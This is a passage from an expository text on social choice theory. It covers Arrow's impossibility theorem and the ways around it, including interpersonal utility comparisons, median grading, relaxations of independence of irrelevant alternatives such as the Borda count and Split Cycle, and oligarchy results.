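The garden has the higher sum. But if utility is cardinal and we cannot compare utilities between people, Ben's unit is arbitrary, and we may multiply his numbers by ten without changing the preferences they represent. The garden then scores 9 + 10 = 19 and the ramp 4 + 30 = 34, so the ramp has the higher sum. A rule that adds utilities therefore breaks the requirement to treat equivalent profiles alike.

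Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not by itself remove Arrow's impossibility. Sen's Theorem 8*2 shows that if utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, no social welfare functional meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are at least three options.

We can see why by reducing the problem to Arrow's. Suppose each person ranks *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, even if the numbers differ. Anna's utilities for *x* and *y* might be 9 and 4 in the first profile and 2 and 1 in the second. Dividing all her utilities in the first profile by 5 and then adding 0.2 turns 9 and 4 into 2 and 1. A change of unit and zero point can always turn one pair of numbers into another pair in the same order. If we make such a change for each person in the first profile, the group ranking must stay the same, because the information has not changed. Everyone's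 utilities for *x* and *y* now match the second profile, so by IIA the group ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both profiles. The group's ranking of two options therefore depends only on how each person ranks those two, as in Arrow's original framework, so his theorem applies.

This argument depends on IIA. With a third option *z*, we could compare Anna's gap between *x* and *y* with her gap between *y* and *z*, and no change of unit would affect the answer. For instance, we could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and add them up. This rule doesn't require utilities to be comparable between people, but it violates IIA, which forbids using *z* to rank *x* and *y*. The Borda count, a points system that uses only rankings, violates IIA too.

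### What comparison makes possible

Now suppose that Anna's and Ben's numbers are on the same scale. Utilitarians rank options by the sum of people's utilities, which favours the garden by 10 to 7. Another rule, maximin, ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is. Ben is worst off either way, with 1 from the garden and 3 from the ramp, so this rule favours the ramp. Maximin is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls compared people's resources rather than their utility.

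Both rules meet all of Arrow's conditions. Each gives every option a single score, so the group ranking is complete and transitive. The score depends only on people's utilities for that option, so IIA holds. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, both the sum and the minimum are higher for *x*. Neither rule has a dictator, because for any person, some set of utilities makes the group ranking go against that person's preference.

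The two rules need different kinds of comparison. Maximin requires only comparisons of levels of well-being, such as whether Ben is worse off with the ramp than Anna is. Its ranking stays the same if we apply the same order-preserving change to everyone's numbers. For example, we can replace 9 with 5 and leave 1, 3 and 4 alone. The ramp still wins under maximin, but the sums become 6 for the garden and 7 for the ramp, so the utilitarian ranking reverses.

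The utilitarian rule instead requires gains and losses to be comparable between people. Adding 10 to both of Ben's numbers does not change how much he gains from the ramp, and the garden still has the higher sum, 20 to 17. But Anna is now the worst-off person under either option, so maximin switches to the garden.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out these assumptions and several others:

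| Assumption about utility | Changes that leave the information the same | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal, no comparison (Arrow's own) | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | No |
| Cardinal, no comparison | A new unit and zero point for each person | No |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Yes, such as maximin |
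| Cardinal, comparable gains and losses | A new unit for everyone, and a new zero point for each person | Yes, such as the utilitarian sum |
| Ordinal, meaningful zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero, separately for each person | Yes, such as counting people below zero |

The last row covers a simple poverty measure. If zero is the poverty line, a society can prefer whichever option leaves fewer people below it, with one person's preferences breaking ties. This rule is crude, but it shows that a single shared reference point is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

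Escaping the theorem does not settle which rule to use. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumed that both levels and gains are comparable, and strengthened Arrow's conditions. They required a rule to treat people alike, ignore anyone who is indifferent between all the options, and not always favour the person who will be best off anyway. The only rules left were utilitarian ones and leximin, which refines maximin by breaking ties according to the next worst-off person. Anna and Ben would still have to choose between the garden and the ramp on moral grounds.

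### Can we make the comparisons?

The escape depends on whether Arrow and Robbins were wrong to reject comparisons between people. Sen thinks they were, at least if the rejection is total. He argues that we can be confident the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we cannot put everyone's utility on one exact scale.

Such rough comparisons can settle some decisions. Suppose we do not know the right unit for Ben's utility, so we multiply his numbers by an unknown factor *k*. The garden then scores 9 + *k* and the ramp 4 + 3*k*, so the garden has the higher sum whenever *k* is less than 2.5. If we are sure that *k* is between 0.5 and 2, we can choose the garden. If *k* might be anywhere between 1 and 5, either option could have the higher sum. Partial comparability can therefore leave some pairs of options unranked, whereas Arrow's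 social ordering condition requires every pair to be ranked.

Sen also objects that Robbins thought only about comparing mental states. People in long-term poverty may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so they may be more deprived than their happiness suggests. Sen would rather compare what people are able to do and be, while Rawls compared general-purpose resources such as income. These are easier to observe than feelings, and they avoid the problem that a person with expensive tastes may be miserable without caviar while a person with modest tastes is content with cheap food. But they measure how well off people are rather than how strongly they prefer the options, and people may disagree about how well off someone is.

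Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, raise the more technical objection that the framework itself cannot distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of scale. If Ben's utilities rise from 1 and 3 to 10 and 30, we may only have adopted a smaller unit, or he may now care ten times as much about everything. A social welfare functional has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same output. Morreau and Weymark propose a more general functional that also takes account of the scales.

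Comparisons of well-being fit some problems better than others. Sen considers voting a natural procedure for elections and committees, but unsuitable for judging social welfare, because votes do not show how badly off anyone is and leave out people who do not vote. An official assessing poverty can use data on income or health, while an election official has only the ballots, although voters could use these to give more than a ranking.

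### Grades instead of rankings

Voters could instead grade each option, using words such as excellent, good, fair, poor and terrible. Grades contain more information than a ranking, because someone who calls A good and B fair has the same ranking as someone who calls A good and B terrible. But grades are still ordinal, since we don't know whether the step from poor to fair is as large as the step from fair to good. Arrow excluded grades along with cardinal utility, even though he argued only against cardinal utility.

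Suppose that the three people in the voting cycle give these grades:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Person 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| Person 3 | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Median | Fair | Good | Poor |

Their rankings are still ABC, BCA and CAB, but ordering the options by their median grades gives B, A, C. With an odd number of people, at least three, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Any set of grades has medians, which order the options, possibly with ties. If everyone grades *x* above *y*, then *x* has the higher median, because most people give *y* at least its median grade and all of them grade *x* higher still. Nobody is a dictator, because if one person grades *x* above *y* and everyone else gives the same two grades the other way round, *y* ranks higher. The ranking of two options depends only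 on their own grades, as the restated IIA requires.

However, the rule can overrule a majority. Persons 1 and 3 both grade A above B, yet B finishes first. *The Paradox of Grading Systems* describes a similar conflict for rules that use average grades. It can occur whenever there are more than two grades, so voters can avoid it only by giving up finer distinctions.

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) developed median grading into a method they call majority judgment. If two candidates have the same median grade, the method removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ. When the number of grades is even, the median is the lower of the two middle ones. Suppose one candidate receives excellent, good, good, fair and poor, and another receives excellent, excellent, good, poor and poor. Both medians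 are good. With one good removed from each, the medians become fair and poor, so the first candidate wins. Only candidates with identical sets of grades can tie.

Taking the median grade gives voters less reason to exaggerate, as it does with favourites on a line, but only if they want each candidate to receive the grade they think is right. Balinski and Laraki proved that no method of this kind fully prevents manipulation when voters care about the order of the candidates, as they usually do in elections.

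They tested their method at a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, assessed 1,247 wines. A preliminary evaluation found that the method distinguished the wines correctly and seemed to suit the competition better than the old points system. But the judges used only three of the five grades 97 per cent of the time, so the evaluation recommended a longer scale.

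Arrow came to accept grades as a real alternative. In a 2012 interview, he described them as "another possible way of thinking about it, which is not included in my theorem".

### When people mean different things by "good"

Median grading assumes that one person's "good" means much the same as another's. Michael Morreau's *Grading in Groups* (2016) shows what can go wrong when it doesn't. In his example, Jack and Jill apply for a job and each take two tests. Mr Easy, a lenient grader, gives a B for scores as low as 60 per cent. Ms Measly, a strict one, requires 85 per cent for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65.

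| | Mr Easy | Ms Measly | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 63% (B) | 88% (B) | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89% (B) | 64% (D) | 76.5% |

An employer who sees only the grades will choose Jack, because he has two Bs while Jill has a B and a D. But Jill has the higher average score, and the graders might well prefer her if they compared scores.

Morreau then considers the extreme case in which we know nothing about where each grader draws the line between grades. Two sets of grades that put the options in the same order could then reflect the same underlying opinions and differ only because the graders' thresholds differ. We therefore learn no more from the grades than from a ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Median grading still meets the adapted versions of Arrow's conditions, but nothing guarantees that its results reflect what the graders think. Morreau proves that no other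 grading rule that meets these conditions can guarantee this either, as long as the group's underlying opinion of two options depends only on what its members think of those two.

Balinski and Laraki had proved a similar result themselves. They accept that without a common language of grades "the road is barred by Arrow's fundamental result", so the disagreement is about whether voters have such a language. Morreau notes that they expect media coverage and debates to teach voters what the grades mean, and he doubts that this would work in a country as large and diverse as India or the United States. Small panels, such as groups that assess medical evidence, can do much more to agree on what grades mean, because they can follow a written protocol, practise on examples and discuss difficult cases. Nobody can train a whole electorate this way, and officials could not correct for a lenient voter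 by changing "excellent" to "good" on the ballot without tampering with the election.

But Morreau's theorem covers only the case of complete ignorance, and real voters presumably agree to some extent about what the words mean. He also suggests that in a large electorate, lenient and strict graders might cancel each other out. In a talk at Stockholm University, he presented a more optimistic result, that under realistic assumptions groups using grades can reach the right decision even when ignorance and prejudice would lead a majority vote to the wrong one. This reason for using grades does not depend on Arrow's theorem, but it applies only when there is a right decision.

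Grades can require a common standard even when only one person gives them. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) considers a scientist who grades competing theories on several criteria, which correspond to the voters. The proposal assumes the scientist uses the same scale for every criterion, so "good" for simplicity, for example, must be comparable to "good" for accuracy.

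Adding information therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility only if the information exists and means the same for everyone. That condition is harder to check than a method's other properties. We can discover that majority rule sometimes cycles by studying the rule, but, as Morreau observes, we cannot discover whether a grading rule is reliable without knowing what people mean by their grades, which the ballots do not show. The same problem can arise with other signals of what people want, including those an AI agent might learn from.

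## Can the ranking of two options be allowed to depend on a third?

Grades and utilities add information that rankings lack, but rankings also contain information that Arrow's conditions forbid a method to use. Under IIA, for example, the group's ranking of A and B can't depend on whether someone puts A just above B or puts ten other options between them. Many methods satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except IIA. *Relaxing Arrow's Axioms* (Chakravarty, Mitra and Mutuswami, 2023) gives the Borda count as an example.

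### The Borda count

This points system is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, although Ramon Lull had proposed it in the thirteenth century. With four options, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, two to their third and one to their last. The options are then ranked by their total points.

Suppose one voter ranks the options ABCD and two voters rank them BACD. A receives 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B receives 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B wins. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B drops to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 points and A, still at 10, wins.

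| First voter's ballot | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABCD | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| ACDB | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

In both rows, the first voter prefers A to B and the other two prefer B to A. IIA therefore requires the group to rank A and B the same way in both rows, but the Borda count ranks them in opposite orders.

The same example shows how a voter can manipulate the count. A voter whose true ranking is ABCD can get A elected by reporting ACDB. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if the other voters don't respond in kind. If they both report BCDA, A and D get 6 points each, while B and C tie for first place with 9. C might then win, even though all three voters actually prefer both A and B to C.

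When someone raised this objection, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the method in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted voters to swear to tell the truth and rid themselves of all sins before voting.

### Changing opinions and removing options

IIA concerns two profiles that contain the same options but different opinions about them. People often confuse it with the idea that removing an option should not change the choice among the rest. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) calls that idea menu independence.

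An example from Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, helps to separate them. Out of 100 voters, 45 rank three candidates *x*, *z*, *y* and 55 rank them *y*, *x*, *z*. Under the Borda count, *x* gets 245 points, *y* gets 210 and *z* gets 145. Now suppose that *z* dies after the vote. Officials could do either of two things:

- Strike *z* from the result. This leaves *x* ahead of *y*, so the death has not changed the order of the survivors, as menu independence requires. But IIA fails, because *x* is ahead only because 45 voters put *z* between *x* and *y*. If they had ranked the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, then *y* would have beaten *x* by 255 points to 245.
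- Strike *z* from the ballots and count again. Now *y* wins by 155 points to 145. This result depends only on how people rank *x* and *y*, but the death has changed the winner, so menu independence fails.

Arrow motivated IIA with the example of a candidate who dies, writing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people think of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody's preferences change in this example, while IIA is about what happens when they do. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the opposite view in 1991.

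The example supports IIA if we require both procedures always to agree. The order of *x* and *y* in the original result would then have to match a recount that ignores *z*, so it could not depend on anyone's opinion of *z*. But this requires more than either procedure does alone, and someone who thinks only one of them is right has no reason to accept it. Peitler and Schlag hold that Arrow assumed both forms of independence, and that weakening either one avoids the impossibility.

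Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who would rather take nothing than take the last apple in the basket, but who would take an apple if there were two. The second apple changes what it means to take the first, so the guest's preference reasonably depends on what else is available. Option Set Independence, one of the conditions in the shutdown theorems, rules out this kind of dependence for an AI agent.

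Peitler and Schlag weaken each form in turn, while strengthening Arrow's other requirements. Both times they get a rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. The 0 and 1 go to the person's worst and best options on the menu if menu independence is weakened, and to the worst and best of all conceivable options if IIA is weakened.

The choice of which outcomes set the scale can decide whether someone lives or dies, as in an example of Pearce's. Under option *x*, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the scale, each child's preferred option counts as 1 and the other as 0, so *x* wins by four to one. If the scale also covers imaginary outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the loss of one toy counts for very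 little and *y* wins.

IIA forbids using preferences about those imaginary outcomes but allows using other facts, so a method could satisfy IIA and still favour *y* because nobody dies. Pearce's example is a problem for IIA mainly when preferences are the only information we have.

### Reasons to keep IIA

In 1963 Arrow gave a second argument for IIA, that social judgments should rest on observable behaviour. We can in principle observe people choosing among available options, but not among unavailable ones. This supports ignoring unavailable options, but IIA also excludes information about available ones. Gerry Mackie illustrated the difference with the American presidential election of 2000. It seems right that the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was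 on the ballot and their preferences about him were as observable as any others.

Another argument for IIA is that it protects against strategic voting. The first voter in the Borda example got A elected by moving B below C and D. Under IIA this could not have changed the order of A and B, because the voter ranked A above B both before and after the move. Proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem systematically connect manipulation with violations of IIA, and the political scientist Iain McLean concluded that without IIA "you have gross manipulability".

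But the same theorem shows that, with three or more options and no limit on preferences, only a dictatorship is fully protected from manipulation. Insisting on IIA is therefore not enough unless we also restrict the preferences that can occur, as with the median on a line. A defender of IIA can still argue that the Borda count is unusually easy to manipulate. That is a reason to prefer other methods, but a difference in degree does not by itself justify an absolute requirement like IIA.

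Maskin thinks the best argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. He imagines a Republican primary with these preferences:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40 per cent, even though 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win with 60 per cent. No voter would have changed how they rank Kasich and Trump, so IIA rules out this reversal. Maskin argues, however, that a weaker condition can rule it out too.

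### Fairness needs a third option

The economist Marc Fleurbaey's objection to IIA concerns the distribution of goods rather than elections. In situation S, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Situation T is the same except that Bob has given Ann one apple and one orange. Both want more fruit for themselves, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S.

One way to decide between S and T is to ask whether either person would rather have the other's basket. The answer depends on how they value apples and oranges. Suppose first that both of them value an apple at 9 and an orange at 7, and then that these values are the other way round:

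| Value of an apple and an orange | Ann's basket in S | Bob's basket in S | Ann's basket in T | Bob's basket in T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 and 7 | 104 | 104 | 120 | 88 |
| 7 and 9 | 88 | 120 | 104 | 104 |

With the first set of values, nobody envies anyone in S, but Bob envies Ann in T. With the second, Ann envies Bob in S, but nobody envies anyone in T. A rule that favours situations without envy will therefore choose S in the first case and T in the second. But Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S in both cases, so IIA does not allow the group ranking to change. Whether Ann envies Bob in S depends on how she compares S with a third situation in which they have swapped baskets, and IIA excludes this comparison.

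Fleurbaey recommends a condition called weak independence, which he traces to Hansson and to Elisha Pazner. It allows the group ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of them. Ann is indifferent between S and the swap in the first case but not in the second, and weak independence allows the group ranking to depend on that difference. Fleurbaey discusses rules that satisfy weak independence together with Arrow's other conditions.

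This works well for fruit, because more oranges can usually make up for fewer apples, so there are many baskets a person likes equally. It doesn't help in an election where everybody submits a strict ranking, because nobody is then indifferent between two candidates. Weak independence therefore allows no more information than IIA does, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

### Counting the options in between

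Maskin's replacement uses information that a strict ranking does contain. His modified IIA requires the group ranking of *x* and *y* to be the same in two profiles if each person ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both and puts the same number of options between them. The group ranking of *x* and *y* may therefore change when someone moves *z* between them, but not when someone moves *z* from above both to below both.

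We count these options because they are evidence of how strongly someone prefers *x* to *y*. Suppose we know nothing about a voter's utilities for three options, and treat them as random numbers between 0 and 1. If *z* is ranked between *x* and *y*, then *x* and *y* have the highest and lowest of the three numbers, which differ by 1/2 on average. If *z* is above or below both, *x* and *y* are neighbours and differ by only 1/4 on average. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger in the first case for any probability distribution that treats the three options alike. He also shows that we can conclude nothing else about strength of preference from the rankings without knowing more about the distribution.

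Modified IIA still rules out the Republican spoiler, because no voter ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, whether the last group puts him first or last. The Borda count passes this test, since Kasich finishes 20 points ahead of Trump for every 100 voters in both cases.

But Maskin's definition of a spoiler covers only candidates who take first places from someone else. In his example with 100 voters, *z* is nobody's first choice, but *x* wins if *z* stands and *y* wins if *z* does not. Supporters of *y* would probably call *z* a spoiler too. The evidence about strength of preference is also easy to fake. If the 45 voters really rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, they can make *x* win by pretending that *z* is their second choice.

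Maskin's main result is that the Borda count is the only method that satisfies modified IIA, an unrestricted domain and a few further conditions. The method must treat voters alike and options alike, and must respond positively when an option rises on people's ballots. Small changes in the shares of voters with each ranking must not cause sudden reversals. If separate groups would each produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also come first when the groups vote together. Nearly all standard voting methods meet these further conditions, so modified IIA distinguishes the Borda count from the rest.

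We can see why by considering only the three rankings from the voting cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB. If a third of the voters have each ranking, the options are in symmetrical positions and must tie. With these rankings, everyone who prefers A to B puts no option between them, and everyone who prefers B to A puts C between them. By modified IIA, the group ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on the share of voters who prefer A to B. That share is two thirds in the tie, so by positive response A wins if it is larger and B wins if it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result, because each voter who prefers A gives it a lead of one point and each voter who prefers B gives it a lead of two.

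Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and he asked whether the result also holds for finite numbers. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) shows that it does if the method is not too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. With exactly three options, the result needs the condition about separate groups. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) gives methods that satisfy modified IIA and fail only that condition, but are far from the Borda count. The condition is unnecessary with four or more options, where *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves, for finite electorates too, that only the Borda count satisfies modified IIA, an unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and options, and respect for unanimous preferences.

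This relaxation avoids Arrow's impossibility, but only the Borda count satisfies modified IIA together with the other conditions. Anyone who objects to the Borda count, for example because it is easy to manipulate, has to give up at least one of these conditions.

### The advantage-standard model

None of the ranked voting methods in practical use satisfies IIA, according to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025). Many of them violate it as drastically as the Borda count does, by reversing the order of two options when nobody has changed their mind about either. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, look for a replacement that forbids such reversals. Their advantage-standard model compares *x* with *y* in three steps:

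- Measure the advantage of *x* over *y*, using only people's preferences between those two. A natural measure is the margin, which is the number of people who prefer *x* minus the number who prefer *y*. The advantage of *y* over *x* is the same number with the opposite sign.
- Set a standard that *x* has to exceed, using everything in the profile except people's preferences between *x* and *y*. The standard is never below zero.
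- Rank *x* strictly above *y* if the advantage is greater than the standard.

Holliday and Kelley agree with IIA that one option's advantage over another should not depend on other options. They think IIA is wrong to require that the advantage meet the same standard in every profile. Suppose two voters rank the options ABC and one ranks them BAC. A has a margin of one over B, and ranking A higher causes no problem. In the voting cycle, A also has a margin of one over B, but B has the same margin over C, and C over A. A method that treats all voters alike and all options alike must accept all three results or none. Accepting all three produces a cycle, so the standard should be higher in this profile.

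Any method that fits the model satisfies weak IIA, which Nick Baigent proposed in 1987. Under weak IIA, if everyone ranks *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, the group cannot rank *x* strictly above *y* in one and *y* strictly above *x* in the other, but it may have a strict preference in one and no strict preference in the other. The Borda count violates this condition, because it ranked B above A by 11 to 10 and then A above B by 10 to 9. Maskin's condition, combined with his other conditions, therefore selects a method that Holliday and Kelley's condition rules out.

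The model also requires that we can order possible votes between *x* and *y* by how strongly they favour *x*, independently of the rest of the profile. If one vote is at least as favourable to *x* as another, it must be enough for *x* to win whenever the other is. Holliday and Kelley prove that a method fits the model exactly when it meets this requirement and weak IIA.

Replacing IIA with weak IIA is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Baigent's result, in its corrected form, is that any method for ranking four or more options has a weak dictator if it satisfies weak IIA and weak Pareto and always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Whenever this person strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group must rank *x* at least as high as *y*.

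Keeping IIA and weakening only the requirement that the ranking be transitive does not work either. Suppose we require only that the ranking be acyclic, meaning that strict preferences never form a loop. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showed in 1977 that if such a voting method also treats options alike and responds positively to support, and there are at least as many options as voters, then some voter has a veto. Similar results hold under other assumptions.

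Holliday and Kelley avoid these results by relaxing both conditions at once. In the model, each comparison has its own standard, so A can fail to exceed its standard against B, and B can fail against C, without A failing against C. We should therefore not expect the group ranking to have all the structure that Arrow required.

Split Cycle, which Holliday developed with Eric Pacuit, is one method that fits the model. It finds every majority cycle, discards the result with the smallest margin in each, and keeps the rest. In the Minneapolis cycle between Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, the smallest margin was in Worlobah's 15-vote win over Arab. If only these three candidates are considered, Split Cycle discards that result, so Arab is undefeated and wins.

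In the model, Worlobah's advantage over Arab is 15 votes. The standard for that advantage is the smaller margin in the chain of victories running the other way, from Arab through Gordon to Worlobah. That margin is Gordon's 73 votes over Worlobah, so Worlobah's advantage falls well short. Arab's victory over Gordon stands because its advantage is 225 votes and the chain from Gordon through Worlobah back to Arab sets a standard of only 15.

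The model also explains a property of Split Cycle that is unrelated to Arrow's theorem. A winning candidate should still win if one more voter turns up and ranks that candidate first. Several voting methods violate this principle. Split Cycle satisfies it because the new ballot reduces every rival's margin over the candidate by one and can't lower the standard by more than one, so a rival who fell short before still falls short. This is some evidence that the model describes something real about comparing candidates and is not merely a way round the impossibility. Split Cycle and the other methods that Holliday and Kelley discuss were also proposed for actual voting, rather than to show that their conditions are consistent.

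The drawback is that the result is less informative. In Minneapolis, Split Cycle ranks Arab above Gordon and Gordon above Worlobah, but does not strictly rank Arab against Worlobah. Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society always has to choose something. Holliday and Kelley reply that it can choose an option that no other option defeats, which does not require a complete ranking. In Minneapolis that option is Arab, but in the original voting cycle all the margins are equal, so Split Cycle discards all three results and the group needs some way to break the tie.

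Removing an option can still change the choice. If Gordon withdrew and officials recounted the ballots, there would be no cycle and Worlobah would beat Arab by 15 votes. Holliday and Kelley defend this kind of change as a matter of fairness. In their example, A beats B by three votes, B beats C by three and C beats A by one. B and C each lose once by three votes, but B's victory is larger than C's, so electing C and not B while all three are running would be unfair to B and B's supporters. If B withdraws, that complaint no longer applies, and C can win.

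## What happens when the group ranking is loosened, or a dictator is accepted?

Holliday and Kelley's methods can leave some pairs of options unranked, but they also violate IIA. A simpler response to Arrow is to keep IIA and require only a less orderly group ranking. The economist James Buchanan thought Arrow had no good reason to require an orderly one.

### Does a group have to be rational?

Arrow argued in 1950 that if a community prefers A to B and B to C, we must say it prefers A to C if we regard it as "behaving rationally". Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applies a property of individual choice to collective choice. He wrote that voting and markets rest on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx (2017), *Quotation of the Day*).

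Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the objection in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. On their view, a group decision is whatever an agreed rule produces from people's separate choices. They argued that unless we think of society as a kind of organism, we have no reason to expect or want these results to form a consistent ranking. They did assume that each individual's preferences are transitive, because otherwise they could not explain the order in economic and political life.

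Arrow defended transitivity differently in his 1963 edition, arguing that it makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to it. In the voting cycle, the chairman could get any result by choosing the order of the votes. We can object to that without supposing the group has a mind, because the result depends on something unrelated to what anybody wants.

Charles Plott, not Arrow, developed this idea in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a group splits its options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again among the winners. The procedure is path independent if every way of splitting the options leads to the same final choice. Majority rule fails this test in the voting cycle, because the option set aside for the second round always wins.

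Path independence does not require full transitivity, however. It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if ties are not. Suppose the group always chooses every option that no other available option beats:

- An option that nothing beats will survive both rounds, however we split the options.
- If something beats an option, we can move up to whatever beats it, then to whatever beats that, and so on. With finitely many options and no cycles, we must reach an unbeaten option. Because strict preference is transitive, this option also beats the one we started from. It always reaches the second round, so the option we started from loses there if it has not lost already.

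Every split therefore leads to the same choice. Arrow's better argument for transitivity supports only this weaker condition, and Sen showed in 1969 that some rules satisfy it together with all of Arrow's other conditions. Adopting the weaker condition avoids the theorem and gives up only the part of transitivity that the argument does not support, but the rules it allows are unattractive.

### Oligarchies

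The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed dropping the assumption that indifference is transitive for a group. Gibbard examined the consequences in a paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, Rawls and Sen taught in 1968–69. It was published in 2014 with an introduction by John Weymark (Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*). Every rule that meets the remaining conditions is a liberum veto oligarchy, in which one fixed group gets its way whenever its members all agree, and society has to be indifferent whenever they disagree. The name comes from the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a measure. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard (2014)) calls this result a dilemma as embarrassing as Arrow's.

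Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. Recall from the proof of Arrow's theorem that a group is decisive if society always adopts its unanimous strict preferences. The whole population is decisive, so with finitely many people there must be a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose that some members of G prefer *x* to *y*. We want to show that they can stop society from ranking *y* above *x*. Take a third option *w* and consider this profile:

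- The members of G who prefer *x* to *y* rank *x* first, then *w*, then *y*.
- The other members of G put both *x* and *y* above *w*.
- Everyone outside G puts *w* first.

All of G prefers *x* to *w*, so society does too. If society ranked *y* above *x*, it would also rank *y* above *w*, because strict preference is transitive. But the only people who prefer *y* to *w* are the members of G who do not prefer *x* to *y*. They would have prevailed against everyone else, so by the first step of Arrow's proof they would be decisive over every pair. That is impossible, because they are only part of G and G is the smallest decisive group. Society therefore does not rank *y* above *x*. By IIA, the same holds in any profile where people rank *x* and *y* in this way, so a single member of G can block a preference.

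The oligarchy could have only two members in a population of millions. Nobody would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the rule would ignore everyone else's preferences whenever those two agreed. If we also require the rule to treat people alike, the oligarchy must include the whole population.

### Three people with a veto each

Suppose three people rank three options, and the group prefers one option to another exactly when all three do. This unanimity rule has no dictator and satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, but it often leaves the group without a preference. Majority rule gave the three bears a clear ranking, but the unanimity rule gives them no group preference between any two temperatures, because Papa's ranking is the reverse of Mama's.

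We can count how often this happens in the 216 profiles without ties:

| Pairs of options the rule settles | Profiles |
| --- | --- |
| None | 102 |
| One | 72 |
| Two | 36 |
| All three | 6 |

The rule leaves exactly one unbeaten option only in the 24 profiles where all three people have the same favourite. Larger groups reach this result even less often. If all rankings are equally likely, three people agree about a given pair one time in four, while ten people agree one time in 512.

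Real people agree more often than this, and they can bargain. Buchanan and Tullock point out that someone may give way on one decision in exchange for votes on a later one, so a series of decisions offers more room for agreement than a single decision. Holliday and Kelley think that unanimity may be reasonable for some small committees, but that giving every voter a veto is impractical where conflicts are bound to arise. If a deadlocked group still has to act, it will usually keep the existing arrangement, which favours whoever likes it.

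### Ties and gaps

When members of an oligarchy disagree about two options, we can say either that the group finds them equally good or that it does not rank them. This choice can affect whether the group's preferences are transitive. Suppose that two people rank the options ABC and a third ranks them CAB. Under the unanimity rule, the group prefers A to B but has no preference between B and C or between A and C. If these are ties, A is as good as C and C is as good as B, so transitivity requires A and B to be tied too, but the group prefers A to B. If the group does not rank C against A or B, transitivity holds, but the ranking is incomplete.

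We might therefore keep transitivity and give up completeness. Weymark proved that this also leads to an oligarchy. In his proof, full transitivity rules out a tie between *x* and *y* as well as a preference for *y*. Since *x* is better than *w*, *y* would again have to be better than *w* if it were as good as *x*. So if two oligarchs disagree about how to rank two options, society must leave those options unranked.

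This also explains why Arrow's theorem yields a dictator. When oligarchs disagree, completeness forces a tie, but full transitivity rules out such ties. Both conditions can hold only if there is a single oligarch, who has no other oligarch to disagree with.

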